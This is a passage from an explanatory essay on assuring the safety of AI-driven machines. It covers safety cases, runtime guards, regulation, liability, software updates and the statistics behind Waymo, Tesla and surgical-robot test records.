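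Assurance 2.0 also requires developers to ask how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose a car in the middle lane passes 1,000 closures of the right-hand lane without entering any of them. This is weak evidence that the car can detect closures. It had no reason to change lanes, so a car that couldn't detect cones might have done the same. Avoiding ten closures of its own lane would be better evidence.

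Small doubts can add up to a large one. Suppose, with invented figures, that one lane closure in 1,000 is of a type nobody listed, the car recognises one in 2,000 too late, and the planner makes the wrong choice at one in 5,000. If each of these failures leads the car into the closed lane, the total could be as high as 0.1% + 0.05% + 0.02% = 0.17% of closures. A fleet that passes 500 closures a day could then enter a closed lane almost every day. Improving the planner would hardly help, because more than half of the total comes from the incomplete list.

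A company writing its own safety case has an incentive to collect only favourable evidence. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official inquiry found that its safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Somebody independent therefore needs to look for the flaws and contrary evidence that the company would prefer not to find.

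### Guarding the AI or trusting it

From an engineering point of view, the understanding row is the weakest part of the case because it relies on a network that nobody fully understands. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that engineers need near-complete understanding of any component that safety depends on. They think this is infeasible for machine learning, so they want to put as little trust as possible in the learned parts and surround them with simpler, well-verified guards.

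The alternative is to make the AI itself trustworthy. The York researchers' method for this is AMLAS, a companion to SACE. Developers using it set safety requirements for the learned component, check that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and gather evidence at each stage of training and testing.

Guards are most convincing when engineers can define the safe limit in terms that ordinary instruments measure. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled drone that must stay within a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays, so the guard can keep the drone inside the block however badly the AI flies. The controller that enforced joint limits on the Seoul surgical robot worked in a similar way, stopping the arm without interpreting tissue.

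A closed lane is harder to guard because the guard needs the closure's location. If it checks the planned path against the main system's picture of the road, it can stop the car from entering a lane that the picture shows as closed, but it will approve the path if the closure is missing from the picture.

The guard could instead have its own simple sensing, like the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. But emergency braking reacts to objects in the car's path, and the gap between two cones is empty, so the guard would let the car into the closed lane and brake only when a worker or a truck appeared ahead. A guard that could recognise the closure would probably need machine learning, and engineers would then have to justify trusting that.

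Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several layers, as nuclear power stations do. A station has a normal control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a highly assured shutdown system. A car could similarly have a main AI, a separate AI that handles only safety, and simple emergency braking. The safety AI would make emergency braking less frequent. It could also have an easier task than the main AI, such as keeping a safe distance from every object without identifying any of them. That might have helped in Tempe, where Uber's software lost track of a pedestrian's movement each time it reclassified her.

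The layers' failure rates can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. If two different networks each miss one closure in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same closure only one time in a million. But if one closure in 5,000 is confusing enough that both miss it, the pair will miss at least one in 5,000, which is 200 times the rate that multiplication gives. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove independence, and they doubt that any training set would have included the Cruise crash, where another car threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path.

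Supporters of trustworthy AI can fairly reply that the guards also depend on learned perception, so developers have to improve it anyway. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches are needed. The two sides still disagree about how much a safety case may rely on a network's training and test results. It needn't rely on them at all for the drone's airspace, but it has to rely on them heavily for closed lanes, even with a guard.

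Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a shuttle bus on its own track wouldn't need such sophisticated perception. Road crews closing a lane could put a radio beacon on the first cone, and a simple guard could detect the beacon without interpreting a picture. This would work only where the crew had a beacon and remembered to switch it on.

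### Who decides before the machine is used

The same safety case might go to a government department, a review board or nobody outside the company. The table shows how this works in late 2026.

| Machine | Who must be convinced before use | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, US federal rules | Usually nobody outside the company | The company certifies that the car meets equipment standards |
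| Driverless cars, California | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and the utilities regulator for paid rides | Test miles, incident data, a description of the safety case |
| Self-driving cars, Britain | The government | Whether the car can drive itself safely and legally |
| Fully automated cars, EU | A national approval authority | Safety documents, the company's safety management, track and road tests |
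| Surgical robots, US | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Usually evidence that the robot is as safe and effective as one already on the market |
| NASA spacecraft | NASA managers, advised by an independent review board | Designs, test results and risks at set stages of the project |

#### Cars in the United States

The federal standards mostly concern equipment, and meeting them shows little about how well a car understands a scene. Under NHTSA's proposed change to the braking standard, the stopping distance of a car without a brake pedal would be measured from the moment its driving system sends the braking command, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A car could pass this test easily and still send the command far too late on a real road.

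The focus on equipment also leads to an odd difference between companies. Zoox needed NHTSA's permission for its robotaxi because the vehicle doesn't meet parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wiping and rear visibility. Waymo's cars have conventional controls and needed no such exemption, even though both companies' software has to recognise closed lanes. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that Zoox's exemption lets NHTSA issue operational authorisations that can expand as the technology matures. This arrangement is closer to advance approval than the usual American system is. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

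For other driverless cars, NHTSA mainly acts after something has gone wrong, by investigating and seeking recalls. In June 2026 it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. A month later it announced a three-year project to gather data for the first national performance standards.

California requires more under rules it adopted in April 2026. Companies must test with a safety driver and then without one before they apply to deploy commercially. For ordinary cars, each stage must cover at least 50,000 miles. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires companies to describe a safety case covering faults, inadequate function, AI, cybersecurity and operations. These categories closely match the division between ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The DMV may consult outside experts, but the rule requires only a "comprehensive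 description" of the case, which may leave out much of the underlying evidence.

The state's utilities regulator, the CPUC, separately decides whether a company may charge fares. It approved a Waymo filing on 14 August (CPUC, 2026), less than three months before the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. A permit doesn't settle whether a system is safe. But because the DMV controls permits, Waymo must now show that its corrections work before its driverless cars return to freeways. Until then, Waymo says it will keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

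That power could shrink. Mondaq quotes a July 2026 letter in which the US transport secretary asked Congress for a voluntary national pilot programme that could override state laws. The secretary also asked for mandatory safety management systems, so companies could face stricter federal rules even as local control decreased.

#### Britain and the EU

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation before it can legally drive itself without a person monitoring it. The government must set safety principles that aim to make such vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with a separate permit scheme for earlier passenger services. In the EU, one member state's approval authority can approve a type of fully automated vehicle, though countries keep some control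 over where it may operate.

Advance approval gives an independent assessor a chance to find a weakness before a vehicle is used on public roads. It also delays vehicles that might prevent crashes, and assessors, like developers, can miss unknown scenarios. Recalls draw on evidence from real roads, but only after other road users have been exposed to the risk. The two approaches work best together, and Britain and the EU both require advance approval and monitor vehicles afterwards.

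#### Surgical robots and spacecraft

Most surgical robots reach the US market through FDA clearance, which requires the maker to show that the robot is substantially equivalent to an existing device. This suits a new version of a robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements. A robot that clipped and cut arteries by itself, as SRT-H did on pig organs, would probably have no close equivalent, so its maker would need to use one of the FDA's more demanding routes.

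No outside regulator certifies that a planetary lander understands where it is. NASA's review boards include experts from outside the project, and senior managers decide whether the project may continue to the next stage. Private launches need a government licence, but the licence mainly protects people and property on the ground and other spacecraft. A lander that crashes on the Moon usually harms only its owners and customers, so it makes sense for them to decide how much risk to accept. Reviews can go out of date, as ispace's critical design review did when the company later moved Hakuto-R's landing site.

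### When the software changes

Software updates create the same problem, because most test results apply only to the version tested. In August 2025, a Waymo release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions also led them to drive past stopped school buses. Retraining a network can have even less predictable effects, since it may change every parameter.

An improved average can hide new failures. Suppose the old software handles 9,950 of 10,000 recorded closures correctly and the new version handles 9,970. The new version may have fixed 35 of the 50 old failures and introduced 15 new ones. Engineers need to examine those 15 before releasing the new version, especially if they all involve the same type of closure.

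A safety case helps show which evidence the team has to renew after a change. If developers retrain only the network that recognises closures, the brake tests still apply, but the team has to repeat the recognition tests. It may also have to repeat the planner's tests, because a network that reports more possible closures could make the car slow down more often, and other cars might hit it from behind.

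UL 4600 also calls for measurements that check the safety case while the machine is in use. For closed lanes, the company could count how often its cars recognise a closure only when they are less than 170 metres away. If this happens more often than the safety case assumes, the understanding claim is false, even if no car has yet entered a closed lane.

Regulators treat updates differently. After its recall in June, Waymo began installing new software on the 16th and returned to freeways nine days later. Federal law didn't require the company to prove to NHTSA beforehand that the fix worked. When a company applies for certain changes to its permit, California requires an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, at least 25,000 more test miles. In the EU, a manufacturer must assess whether an update affects the vehicle's approval and, if it does, go back to the approval authority.

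The FDA can agree to some changes in advance. The maker describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application. A plan for a robot like the one in Seoul might allow retraining on images from a new endoscope if the phase predictor then reached a set accuracy on operations it hadn't seen. A plan that let the predictor choose the phase instead of the surgeon would be much harder to justify, because it would change what the robot is for.

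### Who is responsible when the machine decides

The law can't punish a car, so it has to hold people or companies responsible. With a level 2 system such as Tesla's, the driver remains responsible for supervising it, though the manufacturer may also be liable for a defect. In a driverless taxi, nobody on board is driving. California requires the manufacturer to show that it can pay for injuries and damage its cars cause. Under the state's new rules, police can send the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

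Britain's Act goes further in separating the roles. A company must be legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives itself. A person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drove while the authorised system was in control. That person remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance, and has to take over when the car issues a proper request.

These rules address a problem that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Some blame was fair, because the operator had been watching a television show, but Uber had built in a delay before emergency braking and chosen to rely on one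 person's attention.

A supervising surgeon could end up in a similar position. It would be reasonable to hold the Seoul surgeon responsible for choosing the wrong phase, since that was the surgeon's task, but much less reasonable to blame a surgeon for failing to stop an instrument that moved 10 centimetres before anyone could react.

A new EU directive, which member states have to apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its own update introduces after a sale, or for failing to provide an update needed for safety.

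## How much test results and track records can prove

Regulators and hospitals judge a machine partly by its test results and past use, and people can easily overestimate what a record without failures proves.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

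The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a machine that has completed 300 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1 in 100. If the rate were any higher, the machine would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a failure.

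Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If some deaths occur, the fleet would have to drive much farther. Showing that its death rate is 20% below the human one would take about 11 billion miles.

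Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, by the company's count, and were adding over 4 million a week, so they must have passed RAND's figure of 275 million in early July. But those miles included deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving a Waymo car, none of which appears to have been the car's fault. One was a pile-up in San Francisco that a human driver caused and that included an empty Waymo car. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) dates it to January 2025. A motorcyclist died in Arizona later that year, and a pedestrian died in Dallas in August 2026.

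If all three deaths count as failures, Waymo's rate by late summer was about one per 100 million miles, close to RAND's human figure, with a 95% upper bound of about 2.6. This comparison is unfavorable to Waymo because national statistics count a death once, no matter how many vehicles were in the crash. If only deaths caused by a Waymo car count, the rate is zero, with an upper bound of about one per 100 million miles, barely below the human rate. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

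### Eight organs, four rabbits and one landing

The surgical robot SRT-H succeeded on all eight of its test organs. A robot with success rate R would do this with probability R⁸, which is 5% when R is about 69%. So a robot that fails on three organs in ten would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score.

Counting tasks instead of organs gives the same lower bound on SRT-H's success rate. SRT-H completed 17 tasks on each organ, or 136 in all, which gives an upper bound of about 2.2% on the failure rate per task. At that rate, the full sequence of 17 tasks would succeed 69% of the time.

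The Seoul policy removed the appendix in three of four rabbits. The exact two-sided 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 19% to 99%. In the fourth rabbit, a controller stopped the arm before the policy had acted. An engineer comparing policies could fairly exclude that rabbit, which would leave three successes in three attempts and a one-sided lower bound of 37%. A hospital should count it, because a patient needs the whole system to work.

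To show that a robot cuts the wrong duct in fewer than one operation in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 operations in a row without that mistake. No animal study will be that large, so the first human patients would have to rely mainly on something else, such as a surgeon's ability to step in.

A single successful landing rules out, at 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%. Suppose someone had thought that Perseverance's chance of landing safely with map matching was equally likely to be 99%, as NASA's engineers estimated, or 80%. After the successful landing, they should put the probability that the chance was 99% at only about 55%. A crash would have reduced that probability to about 5%, because a crash is 20 times as likely at the lower success rate.

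Engineers can learn much more from measurements made during the landing, such as the position fix, than from its outcome, but those measurements all come from one place on one afternoon.

### Waymo's crash rates

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. Waymo publishes a comparison covering its 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

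| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The percentages and totals imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% interval for that reduction is about 85% to 99%. The interval for crashes with any injury is narrower, roughly 80% to 85%, because there were about 182 of them.

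Waymo's own researchers made this comparison. They took human crash rates from police records and traffic data for the same areas, included only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They counted crashes regardless of fault. Their crash data and mileage are public, so others can repeat the calculation. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is an earlier version published in a peer-reviewed journal.

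Some of the researchers' choices favour Waymo, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so they raised the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the 82% would fall to about 74%. Waymo's cars are also newer than average, and sometimes there is nobody inside to be hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which they deployed fell just as much. In a Swiss Re and Waymo study of insurance claims, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years.

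The largest gap in the comparison is that it leaves out freeways, so it provides no evidence about the closed freeway lanes that led to Waymo's recalls. The five cities also have little snow, and the researchers could not adjust for time of day.

The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counted crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

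The IIHS result is based on 64 crashes, which gives an interval of roughly 60 to 76% for Waymo's reduction in crashes. It also depends on the researchers' judgement about which minor bumps a driver would have reported. If they had left out as many reportable crashes as they counted, the reduction would still be about 37%.

IIHS found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). The finding bears on some people's worry that cautious robotaxis cause rear-end crashes by braking unexpectedly.

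The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's total crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall may come from a 2025 rule change that let companies stop reporting the most trivial contacts, and sceptics say companies have an incentive to underreport incidents. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at UC Berkeley, told the newspaper that autonomous vehicles are probably safer than people in most conditions, but only where they are currently allowed to operate.

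A record of zero serious crashes can also be much stronger evidence of safety in one city than in another. An average driver covering Waymo's miles in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 serious crashes, according to a company statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than people would also have had none about 30% of the time. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had 11 and Waymo had none, which would happen by luck about once in 60,000 times.

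All of these figures combine many versions of the software. At 4 million miles a week, a new version covers about 17 million in its first month. If it has no serious crashes in that month, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its serious-crash rate at about 0.17 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. Showing that it matches the fleet's long-run rate of 0.01 would take about 300 million miles, or nearly a year and a half.

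### Tesla and Chinese robotaxis

Tesla's driverless taxis had covered far fewer miles by October 2026. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports the company's figures for 3.1 million miles driven without an employee on board.

| Outcome | Tesla's count | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance of zero at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployed | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
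| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0 | 0.52 | 59% |
| Injury | 0 | 9.1 | About 0.01% |

The airbag figure is fairly good evidence, but the pedestrian figure provides almost none. Tesla's injury figure, which looks strongest, counts only injuries in crashes where the robotaxi made the first contact. For example, it leaves out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. The comparison with human drivers is fair only if the human estimate leaves out such crashes too.

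Tesla's mileage also excludes trips with safety monitors, and its service avoids fast roads. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) found a median speed of 1 mph before the 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes on the federal record.

A different definition of a crash can reverse the result of a comparison between robotaxis and human drivers. Early in 2026, the news site Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says people do, according to Fortune (2026). That count included backing into objects at 1 or 2 mph, which human drivers would rarely report.

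According to Electrek, Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles driven with its supervised software in private cars, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Tesla's figure reflects the software and an attentive driver together, and drivers choose when to switch the software on. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calls the comparison marketing rather than serious analysis, and notes that the average American car is more than 12 years old.

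Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence for European approval, cites over 793,000 test miles without a collision caused by the software. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a collision as often as every 264,000 miles, so it cannot show that the system matches even the average US driver in Tesla's own comparison.

Chinese companies such as Baidu also run large driverless fleets. To compare their safety with that of human drivers, researchers would need driverless mileage, crash reports that follow a common definition, and human crash rates for the same streets. China appears to have no public equivalent of the US federal crash file, so totals of rides or kilometres aren't enough to establish how safe these fleets are.

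### Safer on average, with one bad habit

A robotaxi fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall but much more dangerous in one situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet drives 200 million miles in a year and meets an unusual type of lane closure 2,000 times. Human drivers would injure someone at one in 10,000 of these closures, while the robotaxis injure someone at one in 100.

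| Injury crashes in a year | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| At the unusual closures | 0.2 | 20 |
| Everywhere else | 799.8 | 140 |
| Total | 800 | 160 |

The fleet is 80% safer overall but 100 times more dangerous at these closures. The problem would be barely visible in the fleet's average, because fixing it would only raise the overall figure from 80% to about 82%.

If the cars entered the closures without hitting anyone, the average wouldn't reflect the problem at all, because crash statistics omit violations that end without contact. Waymo's school bus violations ended without contact. When the company recalled its cars over them, it was reporting 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers had, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

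#### Which standard should decide

The argument for judging self-driving cars by their average safety is that delaying their use can also lead to injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about 13 injury crashes a week, so suspending the fleet for a month could lead to about 50 more if people drove those miles instead. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, built a model for weighing such trade-offs and point out that accepting a small risk early may bring larger gains later.

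People don't normally accept an average as an excuse for a particular danger. A driver with a spotless record still isn't allowed to pass a stopped school bus. The children getting off the bus bear the risk, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Once a company knows about a repeated failure, it is also choosing to let the failure continue. Waymo itself says that its safety case has to show an "absence of unreasonable risk", and it doesn't use the average to decide whether its cars are safe enough.

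"Unreasonable" is a vague standard, and a strict reading could keep a life-saving system off the road indefinitely. But a company can often restrict driving in the dangerous situation without stopping the fleet. Suppose Waymo would drive 25,000 miles a week in Austin while children are boarding and leaving buses. At the city's published crash rates, leaving those miles to human drivers would add about one injury crash every 15 weeks. That small increase is worth accepting to remove a known danger to children while engineers work on a fix. A good average safety record is a strong reason to let a fleet operate, but it doesn't justify leaving a known failure in place when a restriction would do so little harm.

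### What simulation adds

In the invented example, the fleet met the unusual closure 2,000 times in a year. A simulator could produce that many encounters in a day, in varied weather and traffic, without putting anyone at risk. It also lets engineers test a new version before releasing it.

Waymo used simulation to study fatal crashes, which are too rare to study from its road mileage. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The 82% is more impressive, because in those cases the software had to respond to someone else's mistake.

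Simulated tests put an upper bound only on how often a self-driving car fails in the simulator. If the car handles three million simulated road closures without a failure, that bound is one in a million. But if one real closure in 1,000 has a layout the simulator can't produce, and the car drives into all of those, its real failure rate is at least one in 1,000.

Developers can check a simulator by recreating recorded events and seeing whether the simulated car brakes when the real one did. They can also compare a network's errors on simulated and real images of the same scene. A stricter check is to use the simulator to predict the results of a real test before running the test.

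The Seoul study shows why such checks matter. Yee and colleagues rebuilt a rabbit's organs in a simulator from depth recordings, but used standard stiffness values for the tissue instead of fitting them to the specimen. In three of 16 simulated runs, the policy they eventually chose pushed an instrument more than 10 millimetres away from the point where it enters the body. On the real robot, with a rabbit cadaver, the policy made no such errors in about 18 minutes, whereas about 13 would have been expected at the simulated rate.

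The simulator evidently exaggerated this danger. It may still have ranked the 31 designs correctly, but the team tested only the winner on the real robot, so nobody knows whether another design would have done better there.

### When a better score means a worse robot

The easiest way to test a policy is offline, on recorded data. Engineers give it a recorded image and measure how far its chosen movement is from the surgeon's next movement. In a closed-loop test, the policy's own movements affect the next image it receives, as they would in actual use.

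The two tests can disagree because small errors may add up. Suppose one policy goes 1 millimetre too far left on every movement, and another is off by 2 millimetres, alternately left and right. The first has half the offline error, but after 20 movements without correction it is 20 millimetres off course, while the second is never more than 2 millimetres off. An offline test doesn't reveal this drift because every image comes from the surgeon's path.

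Yee and colleagues found this kind of reversal. Their policy used a vision network already trained on ordinary images, and they varied how many of its final blocks of layers they trained further on the surgical data. They ran each version 16 times in the simulator.

| Blocks allowed to change | Average offline error | Runs with a safety violation | Runs that reached and gripped the tissue safely |
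|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.148 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.146 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.142 | 11 | 5 |

As offline error fell, the number of runs with violations rose from 1 in 16 to 11 in 16. With so few runs, the differences between neighbouring rows could be luck, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be. The more adaptable networks probably copied details of the recordings that stopped being useful once the robot left the surgeon's path.

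A robot that never moves commits no violations, so the number of violations alone would also be a poor basis for choosing a version. The team therefore chose the version with one adaptable block, which finished the approach safely most often.

Recorded traffic is a limited test of self-driving software because the recorded cars don't react to what the software does. If a new version brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind it carries on as before and may drive through it in the replay. Engineers need simulated drivers that react, and then have to check whether those drivers behave like real ones.

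Offline tests are more useful when they measure performance at critical moments. Before operating on live rabbits, the Seoul team set limits for specific events and checked the policy on recordings it had not trained on. The policy detected every closing of the jaws, and its rate of false requests for cutting current was 1.9%, below the 5% limit.
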